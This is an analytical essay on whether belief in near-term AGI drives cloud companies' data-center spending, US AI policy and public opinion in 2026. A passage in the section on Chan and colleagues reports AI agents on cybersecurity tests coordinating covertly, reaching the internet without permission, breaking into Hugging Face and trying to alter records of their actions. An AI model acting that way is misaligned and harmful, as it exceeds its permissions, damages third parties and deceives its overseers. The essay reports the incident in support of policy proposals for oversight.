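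Cloud companies and AI labs both tailor what they say to their audiences. Shareholders worried about cash want to hear about customers, while a lab that is still losing money has to promise a larger future. The cloud companies' silence about AGI therefore doesn't prove that they doubt it, but their accounts do support what they say about demand. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion in the third quarter. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion that quarter, less than the $50 billion or more it had forecast, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

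Present demand explains why the companies are building, but not why they are building so much. After the first jump in Wachter and Wachter's model, the companies own about $1.7 trillion of equipment, which has to bring in about $670 billion a year, or 40 cents for each dollar of equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year, and they need part of that for staff and other costs. Azure's revenue runs at $133 billion a year, but some of that is OpenAI's money counted a second time. Microsoft also has $677 billion of signed contracts that it has yet to fulfill, 73 percent more than a year ago. Those contracts promise future revenue, although new orders in the third quarter were 12 percent lower than a year earlier, when one very large order had raised the total. The companies must be counting on several more years of fast growth. The trillion dollars that Jassy predicted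 without assuming AGI would be enough.

Fear of competitors could push spending above what anyone's view of the technology would justify. Wachter and Wachter raise this objection themselves, citing work by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes nearly everything. Suppose a market will be worth $1 trillion to whoever wins it, and five companies each think they have a 40 percent chance. If each spends the $400 billion its estimate justifies, together they spend $2 trillion on a $1 trillion market. All five believe their own estimates, but those chances add up to 200 percent, so their combined spending overstates what the market is worth.

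In reply, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The required gain is still large, ranging from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. This only partly answers the objection, because a company that expected to take its rivals' customers would buy just as many servers as one that expected servers to become more productive. Alphabet also has its slowing search business to defend, which would be a good reason to spend heavily even if its managers thought AGI was far off.

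Cheap capital is the weakest of the rival explanations. In the model, if the required return fell from 15 to 10 percent, the companies would want about 22 percent more equipment. For them to want 2.7 times as much without any gain in productivity, the required return would have to be about minus 4 percent, meaning investors would accept a loss. Real interest rates also rose during 2026, when the spending was growing fastest.

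Share prices in October suggest that executives were not spending mainly to please shareholders who believe in AGI. Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent after its earnings report and Alphabet's fell further, while Microsoft's rose after it spent less than planned. But earnings may also explain these moves, since Alphabet and Amazon missed analysts' forecasts and Microsoft beat them.

### An investor's measure of belief in AGI

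The investor David Cahn wrote *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* when ChatGPT's revenue was running at about $12 billion a year. In it, he proposed a "market-implied AGI probability" that rises with total spending on data centers, and compared it with a probability based on what scientists think. He thought the gap between them was growing, because companies were discussing enough data centers to use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power while prominent researchers were pushing back their dates for AGI. He concluded that only AGI could justify the companies' plans.

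Cahn never calculates the probability, but a simple example shows what it would take. Suppose $2 trillion of data centers would be worth $10 trillion if AGI arrives and $1 trillion if it does not. Building them breaks even when the probability p satisfies

10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2

so p is about 11 percent. But if the same data centers would be worth $1.8 trillion without AGI, p drops to 2.4 percent. The answer depends almost entirely on how useful the buildings would be in a world without AGI, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about AGI.

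Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, with no AGI and 5 percent extra GDP, ends with about 141 gigawatts of AI data centers. That is more than the lower of the two amounts that Cahn thought only AGI could justify. But they assume that a gigawatt costs $12.5 billion, and another economist they cite puts the cost as high as $40 billion. At that price, 141 gigawatts would cost $5.6 trillion, and Cahn's conclusion looks much more reasonable.

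The other half of Cahn's argument is out of date. Anthropic's annualized revenue was a little over $5 billion when he wrote, and it is now more than ten times that. Several forecasting groups have since moved their dates for AGI earlier. Cahn also thought that Microsoft and Amazon were betting on the spread of existing AI rather than on AGI. Those two account for about half of the five companies' spending in 2026, so even on his view the total would be a poor measure of belief in AGI.

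### How the belief pays for itself

Belief in AGI has more influence on this spending than the cloud companies' statements suggest, because the labs are among their largest customers. Amazon has agreed to supply OpenAI with about two gigawatts of computing capacity, starting in 2027, and Anthropic with up to five. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, Amazon will spend $20 billion to $30 billion to build OpenAI's share, and it must charge OpenAI more than that to make a profit. OpenAI's present revenue is $10 billion a quarter, which does not cover its costs, and this contract with one of its several suppliers would take at least two or three quarters' worth of sales. OpenAI can pay for it only if its sales keep growing or its investors keep funding it.

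Jassy sees OpenAI's order as customer demand, while OpenAI's investors see it as a bet on much more powerful AI. Executives can therefore truthfully cite customer demand even though part of the money depends on the belief that AGI is near.

The belief that AGI is near can also help make itself true. Investors who expect very capable AI fund the labs, which spend much of the money on computing power. That power lets them train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Better models bring in revenue and make the investors' expectation look more reasonable, so the next round of fundraising is easier. Anthropic's share sale and private placement raised $119.5 billion, about seven times its third-quarter revenue.

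The loop is weaker than this suggests. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was a small fraction of OpenAI's, so its customers already cover most of its costs, and it might have grown as much with more cautious investors. More computing power also does not guarantee a proportional gain in ability, and Cahn thought researchers were becoming less sure of the connection. Even where the loop works, it can produce better AI that falls short of AGI, or AGI that is not profitable. The loop can also run backward. When OpenAI lowered its fundraising target by $10 billion in the autumn, it gave up money that could have paid for most of a gigawatt of data center capacity.

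### How a boom can fail and leave something behind

Some economists think overpriced shares can leave an economy permanently better off. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which investors are wrong about prices but the data centers they pay for stay useful.

In the model, AI equipment does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of the equipment. As in Caballero's explanation of falling bond yields, their extra saving lowers interest rates, which makes it cheaper to maintain a large stock of equipment. The economy can therefore settle in either of two stable states, one with little AI equipment and one with a lot.

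Clear-eyed investors never take the economy from the first state to the second. A high price for equipment has to be justified by payouts and price gains at every point along the way, and when there is little equipment, those payouts are too small. Something has to persuade investors to overpay for a while. Caballero measures prices with q, the market value of existing equipment divided by the cost of building it new. The stock of equipment grows at the rate

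ψ log q − δ

where ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices and δ is again the yearly loss of value. In both stable states the equipment neither grows nor shrinks, so q has to be the same in each. High prices are always temporary, whether the boom succeeds or fails.

Investors in the model overpay because they believe in an extra return, x, that does not exist. As the evidence fails to appear, their belief fades:

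x(t) = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

x₀ is the initial belief and h₀ is how quickly they learn. If they start out expecting an extra 10 percent a year and h₀ is 0.25, they still expect 5 percent after four years and 2.5 percent after twelve. Meanwhile the companies are building, and the more equipment there is, the less false optimism the economy needs to stay on course for the second state. If the need for optimism disappears before the optimism does, prices drift down and the equipment stays. If investors lose faith too early, prices crash and the economy slides back to where it began. Mild optimism that lasts can therefore do more than wild optimism that fades quickly.

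In Caballero's model, the people who finance the boom may lose heavily even when it succeeds. Workers never earn less than they did at the start, although their share of total income falls. Interest rates rise during the boom and fall only after the economy has plenty of equipment. Rates did rise in 2026, but the government's deficits explain that at least as well. Caballero's numbers are also illustrations, which he has not fitted to real data. The model shows that a crash in AI shares would not prove that the spending was wasted, but it cannot show which of the two endings is more likely.

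### How quickly chips lose value

Caballero's illustration assumes that equipment loses 5 percent of its value a year, while Wachter and Wachter assume 25 percent for AI equipment. If the boom failed and all investment stopped, 77 percent of the equipment's value would be left after five years at the lower rate, but only 24 percent at the higher one.

Railroads, the usual example of a bubble that left something useful, depreciated slowly. Wachter and Wachter point out that the US network kept growing until 1916, decades after the main construction boom, and that owners abandoned most of the track only after cars and highways had taken the traffic. Most data center spending goes to equipment that wears out much sooner. About 65 percent of Alphabet's recent spending on computing infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went to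 data centers, which it expects to last seven to 40 years. At Microsoft, roughly 75 percent of spending last quarter was on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*.

The assumed lifetime of equipment directly affects reported profits. Alphabet bought roughly $33 billion of servers and networking equipment in the third quarter. Spread over six years, the expense is $5.6 billion a year. Over four years, it would be $8.4 billion. In Wachter and Wachter's calculation, faster depreciation also raises the productivity gain needed to justify the spending, from about 2.3-fold if equipment lasts six years to 3.0-fold if it lasts three and 3.4-fold if it lasts two.

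Nobody yet knows which lifetime is right. Chips can keep running for years, but newer ones make them less valuable. Amazon's next AI chip, due in 2027, will do one common type of calculation six times as fast as the current version. While demand for computing power exceeds supply, old chips still find customers, and they are worth running as long as they earn more than their electricity costs. If supply catches up, old chips will have to compete with newer ones that do the same work for less, and prices could fall quickly. More efficient software has a similar effect. If Meta does make its models ten times cheaper to run, it will need fewer chips unless people use the models at least ten times as much.

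Short lifetimes also mean that companies must keep replacing equipment to maintain their capacity. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, where AI delivers the gain that justifies today's spending but nothing further, replacement costs $441 billion a year, about 60 percent less than their estimate of spending in 2027. Chipmakers could therefore lose more than half of these companies' orders even if AI proved as productive as the companies expected.

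## Official documents, laws and campaigns: what has moved AI policy

Companies can build data centers only where governments let them, and US export rules determine which countries can buy the chips used in them. Some commentators think the belief that AGI is near now drives policy as well as spending. This is easier to check for policy than for share prices, because officials usually put their reasons in writing.

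The table draws on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) and the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

| Document | AGI or superintelligence? | Main reasons given | Force |
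|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's report, November 2024 | AGI, in the top recommendation | US leadership, competition with China | Advice to Congress |
| Stargate announcement, January 2025 | AGI, once, near the end | US leadership, jobs, new industry, security | Private investment |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Neither | Global dominance, growth, security | Agenda for federal agencies |
| Export controls in the Action Plan | Neither | Keeping computing power from adversaries | Existing controls bind exporters |
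| Executive order, June 2026 | Neither | Cybersecurity, national security, AI dominance | Binds agencies, voluntary for companies |

Only the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made AGI a policy goal. Congress created it in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. All 12 members voted for its report, which recommended racing to AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Under the plan, Congress would give AI, cloud and data center companies multiyear contracts, and the defense secretary would give their orders the military's highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill them first.

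The recommendation gives no date for AGI and defines it more strictly than usual, as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second condition describes superintelligence, so a program could achieve AGI in the usual sense and still miss the commission's goal. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military.

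The Trump administration's plan, published eight months later, contains no such program and leaves the development of AI to private companies. Stargate is also a private project, in which OpenAI, SoftBank and their partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI. That averages $125 billion a year, well below what Amazon alone expects to spend in 2026. When they announced it, OpenAI and SoftBank mentioned AGI only after leadership, jobs and security. President Trump promised more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately" and talked about "colossal data centers", in remarks quoted by Just Security.

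The Action Plan's introduction opens with a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, which is close to what economists mean by transformative AI. But it also promises that AI will help American workers by "complementing their work—not replacing it". AGI could replace much of that work, so the plan either assumes AGI is not coming soon or avoids mentioning it.

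The policy chapters of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, don't use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". They call for faster permits for data centers, federal land for them and a larger power grid, because China has expanded its grid quickly while US energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. Some passages do address powerful AI, calling for research into controlling AI systems, tests of whether the best models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and intelligence on advanced AI projects abroad. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that the plan focuses largely on near-term actions.

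The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. "America's AI Action Plan" recommends tighter enforcement and new controls on parts of chipmaking machines, because computing power enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities". People who don't expect AGI by 2027 could still support these controls because they worry about the weapons China could build with ordinary AI.

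At least one of the three officials who signed the plan's introduction seems unlikely to have expected AGI and written about dominance because it sounded more respectable. Weeks later, that official, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's special adviser on AI, wrote on X that stories of a rapid takeoff to AGI had proved wrong. He argued that the leading model was supposed to improve itself and leave the others behind, but the top models were performing about equally well. His observation was evidence against a runaway leader in 2025. It is weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most AI research, because people were still doing most of it when he wrote.

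### The response to Mythos

The June 2026 order followed an ability that AI already had, so it did not require anyone to believe that AGI was near. Anthropic had unveiled Mythos, a model that it says can exploit security flaws in software at an unprecedented pace. Until then the administration had taken a more hands-off approach to AI regulation, according to Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. The model led the White House to speed up policy work it had already begun, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and other officials met Dario Amodei in April to discuss Mythos. The administration also wanted more federal agencies to use the model to find flaws in their own networks.

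Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days of access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix software flaws together.

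Earlier drafts had set 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). According to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks, who had left the White House by then, got the period cut to 30 days and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory.

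The order would be a strange response to fears of an intelligence explosion, because a model that was excellent at AI research could fall outside the framework if it was mediocre at hacking. The 30 days also depend on a plan to release the model to others, so a company could use a new system for its own research for months before offering the government access.

### "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI

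Since September, readers can infer little about what officials expect from the word "superintelligence" in a US document, because the government now uses it for AI in general, not just for superintelligence in the researchers' sense. On September 22, Trump told the United Nations that US documents would call AI "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence".

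Trump has since gone further in speech than in law. In October he called people who say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, but the order binds only federal agencies, and courts limit how far he can press journalists and companies to follow it, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*). On November 6 he said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and offered to work with states that want to expand it, according to the celebrity news site RadarOnline (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). Later that month he said the term would be mandatory in the United States, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026, *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*).

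A critic, Cash (2026), argues in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* that Trump is adopting the language of technology leaders who see AI as an emerging mind that may surpass people. He asks who would govern such a mind if the president casts himself as its only guardian. The question is fair, but Trump's other remarks suggest that he is enthusiastic about an industry. The day before his UN speech, he dismissed technology executives' warnings of catastrophe and insisted that robots would not be attacking people any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026).

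### The campaign to slow the frontier

In the United States, the people whose policy proposals are most clearly based on a belief in near AGI work at AI companies, and many of them want the government to slow their industry down. In June, Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement and called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jack Clark of Anthropic later put the number at about 1,337, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

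Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In November he proposed a law for the leading labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The labs would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices, and the government could block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

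The waiting period would slow an intelligence explosion far more than it would slow progress today, because a fixed delay adds proportionally more to a shorter development cycle. If a lab needs six months to get from one much stronger model to the next, and work on the successor stopped during a 75-day wait, each cycle would take about 40 percent longer. If AI had cut the work to one month, the same wait would make each cycle about three and a half times as long. The effect would be smaller if older models kept working during the wait, as they could. Someone would also have to define "much stronger", or labs could avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps.

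Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI offered one way to draw such lines on November 30. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text:

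perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the word that came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the next one, and so on for n words. (Real models predict pieces of words.) If the probabilities for four words are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, each prediction is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

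Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. This can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting text. His objection is serious because a lab could stay under the limit while its models became more capable in the ways that worry people most.

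### Who would gain from a slowdown

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the industry was shaping regulation to suit itself. The charge has some merit. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor could not. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products can also protect their profits, whatever its purpose.

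But Amodei's rules would apply to the leading labs, including his own, and would let the government stop their training runs. A company that only wanted to keep out small competitors would more likely ask for rules that applied to them. Having to wait before using a new model would also hurt whichever lab is ahead the most. Many of the employees who signed the letter presumably own shares in companies whose value depends on fast growth.

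None of this proves that the labs' leaders are sincere. Calling for a law requires little of them until Congress passes one, and they can keep racing in the meantime. A wait of 60 to 90 days is also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying superintelligence until 2040, as the AI Futures Project proposes. Their opponents have interests too. Light regulation suits venture capitalists like Sacks, and the administration has promised voters jobs from the data center boom.

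### What Chan and colleagues ask of governments

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because one would move faster than normal policymaking. Several of them work for companies that their proposals would cover, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

Their most immediate request is for information. Companies use their newest models internally first, so AI could take over most AI research before outsiders noticed. According to the paper, current reporting rules either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must report. The authors suggest that companies report what share of their research contributions comes from AI, how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labor. Companies would also report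 incidents and how they oversee the systems doing the research. Auditors could test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the labs as US nuclear inspectors work inside power plants.

This is the easiest part of the program to defend, because the data would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. Cunningham and colleagues want much of the same information, because without it they can only roughly estimate how close AI is to accelerating its own progress. Clark reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organization RAND has also advised the US government to spend money now on keeping its options open, since nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go.

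The authors also want governments to develop ways to slow automated research. Governments could require safety measures before a company expands such research, limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period, or prepare to pause particular jobs in a data center. Some systems might have to run on networks with no outside connection. In a recent example the paper gives, OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, then tried to tamper with records of what they had done.

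If an intelligence explosion could turn a small military lead into a decisive one, a rival might attack, or threaten to, before it happened. The paper therefore recommends sharing information about incidents, negotiating agreements on dangerous uses of AI, and developing ways to check that countries comply. To help society adapt, it also recommends emergency plans for sudden job losses or a loss of control over AI, better defenses against biological attacks, and legal limits on how governments use AI.

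The paper acknowledges that badly designed powers to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favored one. Recent events in the US illustrate this risk. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the two disagreed over safeguards on the company's models in classified military systems. Senior officials have reportedly discussed taking government stakes in large AI companies, and Altman has raised the idea of voluntarily giving the government shares in OpenAI. A government that owned part of one lab and could halt training at another would have a conflict of interest.

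Fixed thresholds, published reasons and quick court appeals would reduce the risk of abuse, but each would also make it harder to respond within days. Reporting requirements are easier to abuse than the authors suggest, since a hostile agency can overwhelm a company with demands for documents. But they do much less damage than an order to stop.

### Whether China is in the same race

The administration's main argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead. A common reply is that China isn't racing to AGI and mainly wants to use AI in its economy. Some evidence supports this. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Even the US commission that wanted a race to AGI listed AI as one of several Chinese priorities, alongside chips, aircraft, batteries and robots.

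The two countries differ less than this contrast suggests. China's official plan and the American one resemble each other more than either resembles the statements of the leading labs. In its plan, the White House named slow adoption by large organizations, especially in fields such as health care, as the bottleneck to getting the full benefit of AI. In China, the founder of DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI developers, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba described superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

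Chinese officials have also begun to discuss the risks in terms common in Silicon Valley. On November 3 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

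The essay shows that the idea has reached the party's leading journal, but it doesn't prove that China's leaders expect an explosion soon or would accept limits. A government that was behind would have good reason to encourage its rival to slow down. Still, the essay weakens the usual assumption among American opponents of pacing that China would refuse any agreement. Verification would help, because an agreement that both sides can check doesn't depend on either side's sincerity.

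### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills blamed on data centers. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, was more cautious about the cause in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). It said AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favor AI safety did well. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before. In June, the newsletter had called a bipartisan bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan the best yet, but the bill had poor prospects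 in the old Congress.

Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses, which would require Republican votes. He declared his full support for "Super Intelligence" three days after the election. The June order, which provides for voluntary testing and rejects licensing, also remains in force. A law on chatbots or electricity bills might attract enough Republicans to pass, but it would do little to control the pace of AI research.

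Congressional committees can subpoena records and question executives under oath without the president's signature, so they could ask how much of the labs' research is already done by AI. That would give the public some of the information that Chan and colleagues want, but only when a committee asked, and without standard measures for comparing companies' answers.

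## Polls, ballots and enrollment figures: how the public has responded

The Congress that takes office in January will answer to a public that is mostly worried about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random and found that in each, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. He left out polls that anyone can sign up to take, because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 percent.

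These polls rarely include questions about AGI itself. To judge whether belief in AGI causes the worry, the best clues are what people say they fear, when the fear grew, and what they do about it.

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the latest results, from a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28. It found that 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned.

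| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT was making the technology familiar. Overall concern has barely changed since then, although AI has become far more capable. Since 2023, concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. A belief that AGI is near would not easily explain these opposite changes. AI's existing effects on schoolwork and first jobs are a more natural explanation, although young people may also follow AI news more closely.

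Answers to some other Pew questions became more negative in 2026. In Pew's survey of 5,273 adults on October 12–18, more people worried that AI was moving too fast, and many more expected it to harm the environment and schools, mainly because young adults had changed their minds (Park, 2026, *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*).

Party politics may also affect how people view AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, in which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Only 31 percent of all adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI. AGI would affect both parties' voters, so some of the gap probably reflects distrust of a president who champions the industry.

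### Jobs

In Pew's June survey, 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a faster change on a similar question, with the share who thought advances in AI would reduce job opportunities rising from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Far fewer workers worry about their own jobs. When Quinnipiac asked them how concerned they were that AI "may make your job obsolete", 30 percent were very or somewhat concerned, up from 21 percent a year earlier and 24 percent in 2023.

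The labor market has given the public little reason for alarm so far. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a labor force of roughly 170 million. Goldman also estimates that data center construction jobs are 319,000 above their earlier trend.

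Subtracting one of Goldman's figures from the other would be a mistake, because the layoff figure is a total over three and a half years, while the construction figure is the number of extra jobs at one time. Many of those construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician. The layoff count also depends on what companies choose to say, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It leaves out jobs that companies never filled, which matters most for young people looking for a first job, the age group whose concern has grown fastest.

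Even so, layoffs on this scale cannot explain why seven in ten Americans expect fewer jobs. Most of this fear must be about the future, but it need not involve AGI. Pew asked about the next 20 years and did not ask how many jobs would be lost. Someone who expects AI to replace some call center staff by 2040 would give the same answer as someone who expects it to replace nearly everyone by 2028.

### Children and schools

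In two surveys in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans how AI would affect 13 areas of life. It asked about seven areas in the spring, and in June and July it asked 1,320 adult citizens about the other six. The center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) ranks the areas by the share expecting a positive effect minus the share expecting a negative one. Privacy scored lowest at minus 63 points, followed by children's safety online at minus 50. Jobs scored minus 46, and only medical research had a positive score.

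In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54 percent a year earlier. Annenberg's respondents were much less negative, at minus 11, perhaps because that item also covered skills.

Parents can worry about these things without any view on AGI, since children already use chatbots for homework and company. A parent who did expect AGI by 2028 would also worry about whether any schooling will still lead to a job, but none of these questions would reveal that.

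### Human survival

The fear most closely connected to AGI is that AI will escape human control and kill everyone. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on September 30, found that 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but the words "could potentially" make it easy for respondents to be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

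The share is much lower when a poll asks about likelihood. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. It found that 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 percent expected extinction but didn't name AI, only about 2 percent did both. Allowing for rounding, voters who expected AI to end humanity were scarcely more likely than other voters to name it as a top issue. Either they think the danger is far off, or they don't act on the answer they gave the pollster.

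Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. Harm by humans includes scams, surveillance and AI-designed weapons, all of which are possible with AI well short of AGI. A superintelligence that escaped control would fall under the less common worry.

The longest trend comes from YouGov. Its respondents sign up to take surveys, so its figures are best compared only with one another. In an early poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov found that 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2025) later reported that this concern had risen since March 2025. Over the same months, a smaller share of respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. A growing belief that AGI was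 near should have increased both fears.

### Data centers

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans opposed a local AI data center in a survey on March 2–18, compared with 53 percent who opposed a local nuclear plant. Annenberg found only 49 percent against a local data center at about the same time, probably because it offered a neutral answer. In its next survey, in June and July, a quarter of people chose that answer, and opposition had risen to 61 percent.

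In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the heavy use of resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth cited traffic, crowding or better uses for the land, and a similar share cited costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the few remaining answers were worries about AI itself.

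People don't always know or admit why they oppose data centers, but Annenberg's results also suggest that dislike of AI isn't the reason. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country stayed about the same, at 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer. People who never used AI were much more likely than heavy users to expect it to harm the country, by 54 percent to 29. Yet the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64 percent of nonusers and 60 percent of heavy users. If dislike of AI were behind the opposition, that gap should be much larger.

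On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and supporters of limits won 40. The table groups these results, which come from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election site Ballotpedia.

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
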